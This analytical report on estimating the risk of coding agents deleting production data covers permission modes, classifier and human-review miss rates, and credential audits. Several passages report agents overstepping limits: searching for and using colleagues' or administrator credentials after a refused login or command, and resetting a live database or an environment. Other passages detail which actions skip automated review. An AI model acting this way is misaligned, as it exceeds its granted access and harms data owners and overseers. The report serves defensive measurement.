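Surveys count people, and a single percentage can combine quite different groups. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to. That figure includes developers who only planned to use the tools and so had made no agent tool calls.

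Even two sets of session logs for the same product can give different results. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had installed a logging tool. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it somewhat more often. In Anthropic's telemetry, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. The developers who volunteered were early adopters and may work differently from Anthropic's customers as a whole, or the two teams may have counted stops differently. An organisation that used either figure would have to guess which population its own staff resemble.

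A company can best estimate E, L and M by auditing its own agents, because only the company can match a command to the credentials on that machine and the backup of that database. Published figures are more useful for checking whether the estimates are plausible. Hou and colleagues recommend that developers opt in to logging and be able to withdraw, since the records could easily be used to rank staff. That protection is sensible, but it can bias the audit, because developers who run agents unsupervised against company policy have the most reason to decline.

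Any borrowed figure should also be given with its date, because agents' default settings change. In February, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. The February figures on human involvement predate that change.

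### Recording when a condition starts and ends

Some conditions last until somebody changes them. For example, UpGuard notes that a permission saved in a settings file remains there long after the developer has forgotten granting it. Other conditions pass quickly, such as an hour's unsaved edits or a developer's attention to the screen. A weekly scan works well for lasting conditions, but the analyst needs to know the state of passing ones at the moment of each command. A scan at two in the morning would find nobody watching and most of the day's work committed, neither of which is typical of an afternoon.

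Event logs are a poor record of conditions that persist between events. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes three developers on one team who had turned off approval for their agents' commands, on machines with credentials that could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted production tables. Both were scratch tables that the developers had created for debugging and meant to rebuild, so nobody lost anything and the company did not treat the deletions as incidents. They don't count as destructive attempts either, because the users wanted the tables gone. But as long as approval was off and the credentials were within reach, the same agents could have deleted a table that mattered, and the database log recorded only the times of the two deletions.

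The authors, who work for a company that sells security tools for coding agents, propose a lasting record for such cases. It stays open until someone removes the danger or formally accepts it. Its central entry is the exposure window, which in their example runs from the first verified coexistence of the two conditions until either one changed. Here is the record filled in for a hypothetical laptop:

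| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity and class | Agent can delete production tables without approval |
| Exposure window and scope | March 9 to March 20; one laptop, one database key |
| Mandate basis | Debugging tasks; no ticket asks for production deletions |
| Effective authority and gap | Key permits deletion; no approval step |
| Evidence | Weekly key scan, session logs, database log |
| Owner and disposition | Platform team; fix by March 20 |
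| Remediation | Restore approval; replace the key with a read-only one |
| Closure evidence | Test deletion on March 20 refused |

Suppose the session logs show that bypass mode started on March 2, and the weekly scan was clean that day but found the key on March 9. The key could have arrived on any day in between, so the window lasted between 11 and 18 days. Salomon and colleagues' record includes the dates when someone first observed the exposure and last verified it. Adding the date of the last clean check would preserve this uncertainty. More frequent scans narrow the range and also catch keys that a developer pastes in and removes two days later.

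The analyst still has to convert the window into a share of attempts. Eleven days is 12% of a 90-day quarter. But if the developer was busy with a database problem and the agent made 4,800 of its 12,000 tool calls that quarter during those days, 40% of its calls fell within the window. If attempts scale with calls, 40% is the better estimate of how often an attempt on that laptop would have met both conditions. To get a figure for the whole company, the analyst adds up the calls made inside every laptop's windows and divides by all the calls the company's agents made.

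## Measuring how often agents run without effective review

An analyst estimating L, the probability that a destructive command gets past the checks meant to stop it, needs to know how often each kind of review applies and how often it fails. Most published figures on both come from Anthropic and concern Claude Code. In Anthropic's largest test, people who approved commands by hand stopped about one dangerous command in seven.

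### What checks a command

A person can approve a command, a saved rule can approve it, a second AI model can review it, or it can run unchecked. Three popular coding agents offer all four options under different names. The names below come from Anthropic's documentation, Cursor's *Run Modes*, and *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a command can reach.

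| What checks the command | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, each time | Manual mode | Default mode, for actions outside the sandbox | Allowlist mode with an empty list |
| A rule saved earlier | Allow-rules, Accept Edits mode | Prefix rules | Allowlist mode |
| A second model | Auto mode | Auto-review | Auto-review |
| Nothing | Bypass mode | Full Access | Run Everything |

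These categories apply to individual commands, so one session can include several of them. If a user in Manual mode has a rule that allows any Python command, the agent can delete files with a Python script without prompting the user. In Accept Edits mode, the agent can delete files in the project folder with `rm`, the standard removal command, without asking.

Automatic review also misses some actions. In auto mode, Claude Code edits files inside the project folder without consulting the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* justifies this on the grounds that users can review those edits through version control. That doesn't help if the agent overwrites uncommitted work, and overwriting was the most common damage in the incidents that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined. OpenAI's reviewer receives only requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative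 snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's own agents, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and had no review. L is therefore 1 in both products when an agent overwrites a project file with its editing tool, even with automatic review on.

Bypass mode keeps a few checks. For example, Claude Code still asks before it runs `rm` on the user's home directory, and in the terminal it refuses to run the command if nobody answers within two minutes. The check misses some commands, and users can turn it off. It also doesn't cover a request to delete a cloud database, so L is still 1 for that request.

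### Runs with nobody present

In some runs, the agent has no user to ask for approval. Help Net Security's *Cursor Automations turns code review and ops into background tasks* (2026) describes agents that start on a schedule or in response to an event, such as an incident alert or a newly merged pull request (a set of proposed code changes). Other agents run as a step in an automated pipeline that tests and releases software.

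An unattended run may still have strict controls. By default, current versions of Claude Code start pipeline runs in Manual mode and refuse any command that needs approval, unless a saved rule or a custom program approves it. L is then 0 for the refused commands and 1 for the approved ones. If a developer gets tired of the refusals and starts the same job in bypass mode, L is 1 for nearly every command.

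Cursor's cloud agents never ask for approval. Each runs on its own dedicated machine, so the risk depends mostly on that machine's credentials, which are part of E. Nuro, one of Anthropic's customers, runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and its staff review the finished work in the morning. They can reject bad code at that point, but it is too late to prevent a deletion made during the run.

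Anthropic's figures on permission modes cover interactive sessions, so an organisation with many scheduled jobs has to count those itself.

### Logging the kind of review

Claude Code can send a record of every permission decision to a company's monitoring system. Each record has a source label, such as "user_temporary" when someone chose "Yes" at a prompt. The label "config" covers saved rules, the current permission mode and tools that are always safe. According to Anthropic's documentation, the record doesn't indicate which of these applied. A harmless file listing in Manual mode and a deletion in bypass mode can therefore have the same label.

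A hook, which is a small script that Claude Code runs at set moments such as before each tool call, can fill the gap because every hook receives the current permission mode. The hook's record and the permission record share an identifier, so an analyst can join them. Another hook covers calls that auto mode denies. Administrators also have to turn on logging of command details, which is off by default. Without it, the analyst can count rejected shell commands but not read them.

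| What the joined log contains | How to count the command |
|---|---|
| Interactive session, Manual or Accept Edits mode, decision by the user | Approved or rejected by hand |
| Interactive session, Manual or Accept Edits mode, "config" | Standing permission, after removing read-only tools |
| Auto mode, shell command | Automatic review, unless a narrow saved rule applied |
| Bypass mode | No review |
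| Any mode, job tagged as scheduled | Nobody present; sort by saved rule, automatic review or no review |

The tag in the last row is necessary because the existing labels are inconsistent. When a command matches a saved rule, the label is "config" in an interactive session but "user_permanent" in a pipeline run, so a count of the "user" labels would include automated approvals as human decisions. Claude Code lets administrators add their own labels to the data, so each scheduled job can be tagged.

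Claude Code also logs changes in permission mode, but that log can miss a session that starts in bypass mode and stays there. Optional tracing records how long each call waited for a permission decision. If a user approved a long shell command in half a second, they almost certainly didn't read it.

### How many users leave review off

| Published | Population | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
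| January 2026 | 18,470 settings files on public GitHub | Allow any Python command without asking | 14.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions | Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% |
| February 2026 | Claude Code users at 750 sessions | Sessions with full auto-approve | Over 40% |
| August 2026 (June data) | Active command-line users of Claude Code | Have created an allow-rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
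| August 2026 | Interactive Claude Code sessions | Start in bypass mode | 25% |
| August 2026 | Claude Code permission prompts | User approves | 97% |

The January figure is from UpGuard, the February ones from Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, and the August ones from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

The February figures cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025. Someone had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February, so the 40% describes unusually heavy users. They may have come to trust the agent, or people who dislike prompts may use it more.

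Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.) The most common reasons were that the agent needed missing context or corrections (32%) and that it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic interprets the higher rate as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Even if that is right, stepping in offers little protection against deletion, because it can come too late. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and interrupting the agent after that would not have saved any of it.

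The June data on allow-rules show that many people in Manual mode see few of the prompts that matter. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing interpreters such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent because a script can do almost anything. The share of users with a shell allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This figure can't be added to the 25% of sessions that start in bypass mode, because it is a share of users, not sessions.

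UpGuard's scan probably understates how easily an agent can delete files. Of the scanned files, 22.2% allowed any `rm` command and 29.0% allowed any use of `find`, a search tool that can also run other commands on the files it finds. So at least 29% of the scanned files let an agent delete something without a prompt, and the share is higher unless every one that allowed `rm` also allowed `find`.

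The developers who published these files may be less careful than average, which would make broad rules look more common than they are. But each file covers only one project, and a developer with ten projects may have a broad rule in just one of them, so the share of files with a broad rule understates the share of developers who have one. This may help explain why 14.5% of files allowed any Python command in January, while 43% of users had a broad interpreter rule by June.

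Comparable figures for other products are scarce. Trębacz and colleagues report that most of the text Codex Desktop processes inside OpenAI comes from Auto-review sessions, but they give no breakdown for public users. OpenAI's staff are not representative of those users, because the settings in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* require employees to work inside the sandbox, which rules out Full Access. Even so, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users had allowed every command beginning with "python". Cursor documents its modes but not how many people use each one.

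The closest available measure for GitHub Copilot covers finished work. Amplifying, a website that tracks coding agents, examined 230 merged pull requests by Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code in May and June 2026, and found that 44.3% had no human reviewer. That figure can't be used for L, because an agent can delete something while producing a pull request that later gets a careful review. In *AI Agent Autonomy*, jellyfishresearch reports low supervision in more than 80% of long-running turns. Low supervision by people doesn't mean there was no review, since a classifier may have checked every command.

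### Why approval is not review

The 97% approval rate could come from careful reviewers, because most prompts are for harmless commands. If one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of prompts, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. We therefore can't estimate L from the approval rate.

There are better reasons to doubt that people read permission prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests, although a plan gives them more to disagree with. In Cursor's article *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak also argue that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

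Measuring how well people catch dangerous commands requires planting some and counting how many get through. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode. The testers rejected 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

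Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers rejected six that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check would have lowered the share of commands missed only slightly, from 11.0% with auto mode alone to 10.4%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but would have caught about 16 if the two checks had been independent. Multiplying the two miss rates assumes independence and gives 9.5%, which is slightly too low.

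Testers also rejected fewer of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. L under manual approval may therefore be closer to 0.95 than to 0.86 for attempts late in a long session. Fewer prompts might make people pay more attention to each one, but the study did not test this.

Anthropic commissioned the study and published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. Given the sample size, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. The bigger uncertainty is whether testers behave like developers at work. They had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, and a developer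 might find it harder to notice an ordinary deletion command with the wrong database name.

An organisation could repeat the test with its own staff and its own kinds of mistakes.

### How often automatic review fails

| Test | Dangerous commands | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, tester study | 1,053 planted in prompts | 11% |
| Claude Code auto mode, earlier test | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
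| Claude Code auto mode, after changes | Synthetic attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic cases of an agent overstepping | 9.7% |

The 52 real actions are the closest match to a destructive attempt as defined here. They come from sessions in which an Anthropic employee refused an action or someone flagged it later. Such cases are hard to collect, and with only 52, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed. Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so its miss rate on such cases may now be different.

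In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, an agent asked to clean up a pull request might overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic could have made the classifier stricter, but it would then have blocked more harmless actions. The fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. A slower second stage rechecks whatever the first stage flags, which cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

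The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. This makes it more independent of the agent than a user who relies on those explanations. But Anthropic also removes the results of earlier commands, to protect the classifier from hostile instructions hidden in files and web pages. Suppose an agent lists a company's databases, mistakes the live one for a test copy and tries to delete it. If the database's name is uninformative, the classifier may be unable to tell that it is live. Claude Code now addresses one such case by checking for uncommitted work before a command that would discard it, and giving the classifier the result.

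Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

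This comparison uses real work, but users chose their own modes, so those in auto mode may have had different tasks or more careful habits. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag a session because auto mode blocked something in it, auto mode's total will include more harmless sessions, which will lower its percentage even if auto mode is no safer. The comparison supports the claim that auto mode is at least as safe as typical manual approval, but neither percentage is an estimate of L.

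Counts of blocked commands are even weaker evidence. Anthropic cites a customer, the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a denial, as a sign that the classifier is useful. But all of those denials could be false alarms, because a false alarm rate of 0.4% per call would produce at least one denial in about 10% of sessions with 25 tool calls, the median that Zhu and colleagues found.

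Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. It describes auto mode as a big improvement on bypass mode but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully. The tester study suggests that few people read commands that carefully.

### Combining the modes

If b is the share of destructive attempts made in bypass mode, and m is the miss rate of whatever reviews the rest, then:

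L = b + (1 − b) × m

With 25% of attempts in bypass mode and the rest under manual approval, L is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.864, or about 0.90. If auto mode replaces manual approval, L falls to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.11, or about 0.33.

| Attempts in bypass mode | Rest under manual approval | Rest in auto mode, 11% missed | Rest in auto mode, 17% missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 11% | 17% |
| 25% | 90% | 33% | 38% |
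| 62.5% | 95% | 67% | 69% |

The middle row assumes that bypass sessions, which are a quarter of all sessions, also account for a quarter of attempts. The last row uses the share of tool calls from the earlier example, in which a company's bypass sessions were five times as busy as its other sessions.

Once auto mode covers the other sessions, most of the commands that proceed come from bypass sessions, with a share of three-quarters in the 33% case. In that case, moving half of the bypass sessions to auto mode would reduce L to about 0.22, whereas a perfect classifier would reduce it only to 0.25.

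The values of L in the manual column are probably too low, because they rest on the assumption that every dangerous command outside bypass mode produces a prompt. If saved rules let half of those commands run without a prompt, L in the 25% row rises from 0.90 to 0.95. Saved rules affect auto mode less because it suspends the broadest ones, such as permission to run any Python command.

In the earlier example of a company with one dangerous attempt a year, someone was watching 60% of the time and stopped five of every six commands they saw. If they stopped only 13.6%, as the testers did, L would be 0.92 instead of 0.5, and the company would expect nearly twice as many loss events.

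### What the new default did to the figures

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview on March 24, 2026, and made it available to all Claude Code users on July 10, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). On August 14 it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic has since extended the default to every plan, provided the software is up to date.

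Before March, auto-approved commands in Claude Code usually ran unchecked. Now a classifier may have reviewed them. A company's share of auto-approved sessions could therefore rise from 40% in February to 85% in October mostly because sessions moved from manual approval to a classifier that catches more. A manager could easily mistake that rise for a collapse in oversight. The 97% approval rate is also easy to misread, because the people who still see prompts are mainly those who chose Manual mode or whose organisations require it.

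The new default probably had less effect on the use of bypass mode. Users who had already set a different default can keep it, and on most plans Claude Code prompts them only once about switching. Someone who chose bypass mode in the spring may still be using it, so it is unclear how much the 25% figure has changed since August.

Other products changed around the same time. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. According to OpenAI's documentation, it changes only who reviews a request, not what the agent may do without asking. In May, Cursor stopped offering new users the option to approve every action and made its own Auto-review the recommended default.

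A company that tracks these figures should count manual approval, saved rules, automatic review and bypass mode separately, and start a new data series whenever a default changes. It should also log the software version, since two developers who never changed their settings can start in different modes if one of them hasn't updated.

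## Measuring whether production credentials are within reach

A command that gets past review can do damage only if the agent can log in to the target system. E in the formula is the probability that it can, which the earlier example assumed to be 0.1. A company can measure E for itself by checking each credential against four conditions. Nobody appears to have published a general figure, though security companies have counted many passwords and keys on developers' machines.

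### Four conditions for reach

A credential gives an agent destructive access to a live system only if:

1. it is present somewhere the agent can read or use it;
2. it still works;
3. it permits the deletion or change;
4. the agent's machine has a network path to the live system.

Here are the four conditions for the hypothetical company with ten destructive attempts a year. Build servers are machines that automatically test and release software.

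| Share of attempts meeting each condition | Laptops | Build servers |
|---|---|---|
| A login for the live database is present | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The login still works | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| It permits deletion | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The machine can connect to the database | 0.4 | 1 |
| E (the product) | 0.05 | 0.3 |

Each figure is a share of the attempts that met the conditions above it. If laptops account for 80% of attempts and build servers for 20%, E for the whole company is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1. Build servers contribute more than half of that total because a server that releases software needs a working login and a connection to the live system.

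All four conditions have to hold for the same credential. An expired administrator password and a working read-only login don't together give destructive access. If a machine has several logins, the analyst should check whether at least one of them meets all four conditions, and count the machine once.

Counting every secret would put E much too high. A scanner that looks for anything resembling a password or key might find one on 95% of machines, but most of those secrets are for other services, have expired, or are copies of the same key. Using 0.95 as E would raise the estimate from one loss event every two years to nearly five a year.

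Counting only the credentials that the company deliberately gave its agents makes the estimate too low, because it leaves out those the agent inherits from the developer. If the company gave agents production credentials in 2% of attempts, the estimate falls to one loss event every ten years. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, lists what agents usually inherit, such as the keys for logging in to other machines, a GitHub token and a saved cloud login. Agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, also widen access. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) explains that many of them run directly on the user's computer and can read its cloud credential files without anyone granting access to a particular key. Security researchers call this kind of access ambient authority.

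Managers seem to know that agents have excess access. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than they need, and more than half reported that agents at least sometimes inherit access meant for people or other systems. These percentages reflect opinions, so they can't replace any of the figures in the table.

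### Auditing the chain

The analyst should run the audit from the agent's user account, on the agent's machine and inside its sandbox if it has one. A scan with administrator rights will turn up files that the agent can't open.

The inventory should cover four places:

- **Files.** StepSecurity's *Credentials*, the manual for a tool that inventories developers' machines, names the AWS, npm and Docker credential files as ones that malware routinely reads. Project settings, command histories and AI tools' own folders belong on the list too. GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding secrets, reports that about 40% of the high-risk and critical secrets in its analysis of developers' machines were in AI tools' directories and log files.
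- **Environment variables.** These are named values that the operating system passes to each program, including the agent.
- **Inherited logins.** A cloud provider's command-line tool may stay logged in for days, and the agent can use it without seeing a password.
- **Connectors.** These programs link an agent to an outside service, usually through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A connector may hold a login of its own. It may also let the agent read messages that contain passwords: 28% of the internal leaks that GitGuardian recorded in 2025 were only in tools such as Slack and Jira.

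An inventory of working passwords would itself be dangerous. The analyst can instead store a fingerprint of each credential that can't be turned back into the original but still makes it possible to merge duplicates.

The analyst can check whether a credential works without changing anything. AWS has a request that returns only the identity behind a key, and a database can return the name of the logged-in user. Permissions are harder to check, and nobody should test them by trying a deletion on live data. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has a query that shows whether a login may delete rows from a given table. Permission to remove the whole table depends on who owns it, which takes a separate query to check. AWS has a simulator that evaluates whether its access policies would allow a given action. The analyst should test network access from the agent's machine with the developer's usual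 connections open, since a security team's server may be able to reach systems that the agent's machine can't, or the reverse.

It's wise to warn the security team before testing whether credentials are valid, because some companies plant decoy credentials that raise an alarm when anyone uses them.

According to GitGuardian, 46% of the critical secrets it finds have no safe automated test. The audit should treat such credentials as working until their owner confirms otherwise, because marking them invalid would lower E without evidence that they don't work.

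The company then repeats the audit for laptops, build servers and any cloud machines that run unattended agents, and weights the results by each machine type's share of attempts. Salomon and colleagues recommend that after the company fixes a problem, it test every affected machine again to confirm that the live system blocks the deletion or requires separate approval.

### What scans of real machines have found

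The largest public sample of developers' machines comes from Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through npm packages in November 2025. It collected secrets from the machines that installed the packages and posted those secrets in public GitHub repositories. GitGuardian downloaded 20,649 of those repositories and removed false positives. Its report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), counts 294,842 occurrences of 33,185 unique secrets on 6,943 machines. At least 3,760 of the unique secrets, about 11%, still worked when GitGuardian tested them.

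That 11% is probably lower than the share that worked on the day of the theft, because owners had already cancelled many keys. The mix of secrets is also unusual. More than a quarter of the working ones are GitHub tokens, because the malware needed one to upload what it stole. These tokens may let an agent delete a code repository, but not a customer database. The component meant to collect cloud logins nearly always returned an empty file, so the sample may contain too few of the credentials that matter most for E.

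GitGuardian classified 59% of the machines as build runners, which carry out automated build and release jobs, and the other 41% as personal workstations. Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* examined the same attack and put only 23% of infections on developers' machines. The split evidently depends on how each company identified machines from the stolen data. Both samples also include only machines that installed an infected package, and these may not resemble the machines where agents work.

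GitGuardian's counts per machine may also overstate how many different keys a machine holds. In its histogram, 44% of machines have more than ten secrets and nearly 6% have more than a hundred. The text of the full report gives about 30% for the first figure, but the histogram's bars add up to the right number of machines. Those bars imply at least 125,000 secrets, nearly four times the number of unique ones, so they must include copies or secrets that several machines share. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on average, so a machine with more than ten secrets may have only a few different keys.

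GitGuardian later found an average of 150 secrets per developer laptop in an early-access programme. Some machines had thousands, which raises the average. The company has not published how many laptops it scanned or what share of the secrets worked.

The share of secrets that work also varies with where they are stored. GitGuardian examined self-hosted GitLab code repositories and Docker images (ready-to-run software packages) that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet. Among credentials for databases and other data storage, 4% worked in the repositories and 32% in the images. An analyst who applied an average of 11% to a build server could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

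GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP connector configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 (8.8%) worked. About 300 of the working secrets (14%) were logins for PostgreSQL databases. More than half were keys for Google services and for web search and scraping tools, most of which couldn't be used to delete a database. The share of database logins that work may be higher than 8.8%, because an outside tester can't confirm a login that works only inside its owner's network.

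Skverer (2025) and colleagues at Astrix, a security company, collected 5,205 open-source connector projects from GitHub for *State of MCP Server Security 2025* and had a language model read their instructions for users. The model classified 88% as needing credentials and 53% as relying on static keys, which keep working until someone cancels them. Only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard that can issue short-lived tokens with limited powers. Another 26% mentioned credentials of a type the model couldn't identify. One reason for the static keys, according to Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), is that many of the services people want to connect don't support OAuth.

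These percentages are shares of published projects, so a connector that nobody installs counts as much as one with a million users. About 30% of the repositories the team downloaded were not real connectors, so the percentages may be based on about 3,600 projects instead of 5,205. The biggest gap for estimating E is permission, because the model couldn't reliably distinguish connectors that change data from ones that only read it.

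None of these sources gives the share of agent sessions with destructive access to production. They count secrets, machines or software projects, and they cover the first two conditions much better than the last two. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closest, classifying about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by their main purpose. Operating software, which includes deploying it, configuring it and monitoring systems, was the main purpose of 17% of sessions, and the share rose from 14% to 21% between October 2025 and April 2026.

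That figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of E. Someone can deploy software to a test system without any live credentials, and an agent fixing a bug may have an administrator's key in a nearby folder. The study also leaves out non-interactive runs, such as those on build servers. To measure E across many companies, researchers would need session logs and credential audits from the same machines.

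### Agents that look for another key

Two agents on the same laptop can reach different credentials, because one may stop when a login fails and the other may look for another credential, as the PocketOS agent did. Anthropic describes a similar case from its internal incident log, in which an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, searched environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. Auto mode has a rule against scanning credential stores for usable tokens, but Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and searching files skip the classifier. In some cases, the classifier may therefore be able to intervene only when the agent tries to use a token it has found.

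Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, measured how often agents use a colleague's credential after their own login is rejected. They cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through and had another model play the user and the computer for up to three more exchanges. The user asked the agent to upload its work and propose it for merging, but the service rejected the agent's login. A nearby file contained a working credential belonging to a named colleague. DeepSeek V4 Pro used it in 6 of the 100 cases. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra did so less often, with the lowest rate at 1 in 100. With so few cases, chance could explain the difference, and the true rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro could be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

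Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, found a higher rate of credential use in a different setting. They gave four small open models restricted database logins and hid an administrator's credential in one of the tables. In 4,032 trials, the models came across the credential 106 times and used it in 24 of those cases (23%), usually just after a command had been refused. Qwen3.5-9B accounted for 20 of the 24. The 23% is only a rough guide, because these models are far smaller than the ones in commercial coding agents and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data.

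One task in the experiment was designed to tempt the models into using the hidden credential, but none of them found it in 288 trials. In 127 of those trials they guessed administrator logins instead, and every guess failed. One of those guesses might have worked on a system that still has its factory password, so an audit should try default passwords as well as look for stored ones.

An analyst can include this behaviour by splitting E:

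E = g + f × u

Here g is the share of attempts in which the agent has a usable login from the start, f is the share in which it has none but could find one, and u is the chance that it finds and uses one. In the example, g is 0.02 and f is 0.08. If u is 0.06, E is about 0.025, and if u is 0.23, E is about 0.04. If u is 1, E is 0.1, the figure from the four-condition table.

Most companies can reasonably assume that u is 1. The published rates come from tasks that didn't involve deleting a live database, and u can change as soon as a developer switches models. The audit measures g and f directly, whereas a low value of u is a guess about how an agent will behave when it gets stuck.

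### A live database and an AWS outage

In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live database on Supabase, a database hosting service, and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. The model didn't need to search for credentials, because the developer had given it a login that met all four conditions.

According to Antipov, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command can use a "shadow" database, a disposable copy that it empties and rebuilds, but the agent gave it the address of the live database. The command reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared completely because the project's outdated files didn't mention them. The agent noticed the damage and told the developer.

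A reviewer could easily have missed the danger in the command, since "diff" normally means a harmless comparison. A login without permission to change the tables would have stopped the reset no matter how the agent misread the option.

The recovery may have been more complete than Antipov reported on July 30. Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*, published five days later, cites a final update that the developer had restored everything within hours, partly with another model's help. It adds that the developer considered the site a low-stakes test project. If the later account is right, the harm was some downtime and unplanned repair work.

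The other case involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In February 2026 Reuters reported, citing the Financial Times, that a system used by customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had been down for 13 hours in December 2025. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and the agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder, the Financial Times cited four people familiar with the matter.

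Amazon disputes this account of the cause and blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions). It argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It says the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that it received no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorization by default.

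The two explanations are compatible. The Financial Times described a destructive attempt, which counts towards A, while Amazon described a role that made the attempt possible, which is E. Amazon may well be right that a person with the same role could have caused the outage, but that doesn't explain why the agent chose to delete the environment. Adversa AI adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve changes to production, and that the engineer's permissions let it skip this step. If so, the role also removed a protection layer. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

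### Which condition each control changes

Three common controls reduce E in different ways, and the two incidents show where each would have helped.

| Control | Condition it changes | July 2026 database | Kiro outage, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access by default | Permission | Would have stopped the reset | Would have stopped it, unless the engineer had raised the agent's access for the job |
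| Short-lived credentials | Whether a key still works, and whether one is lying around | Little effect, since the login was in use | Little effect, for the same reason |
| Separate environments | Presence and network path | Would have stopped it, if the agent had only a test database | Little effect, since the job was in production |

Read-only access is the most direct of the three, because it still works when the agent is confused about which database it is using. Salomon and colleagues recommend it, with temporary extra access when a task needs it, for a team that had switched off approvals and had production logins within reach. But a restricted login may still allow writes. Kaya and colleagues set up restricted roles based on the database makers' own documentation. Nearly all of these roles blocked commands that remove or empty a whole table, but most still let the agent delete rows.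 On four of the systems, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, the restricted roles barely reduced the loss of original rows. A read-only database login also doesn't stop an agent from using a cloud token to delete the disk that stores the database.

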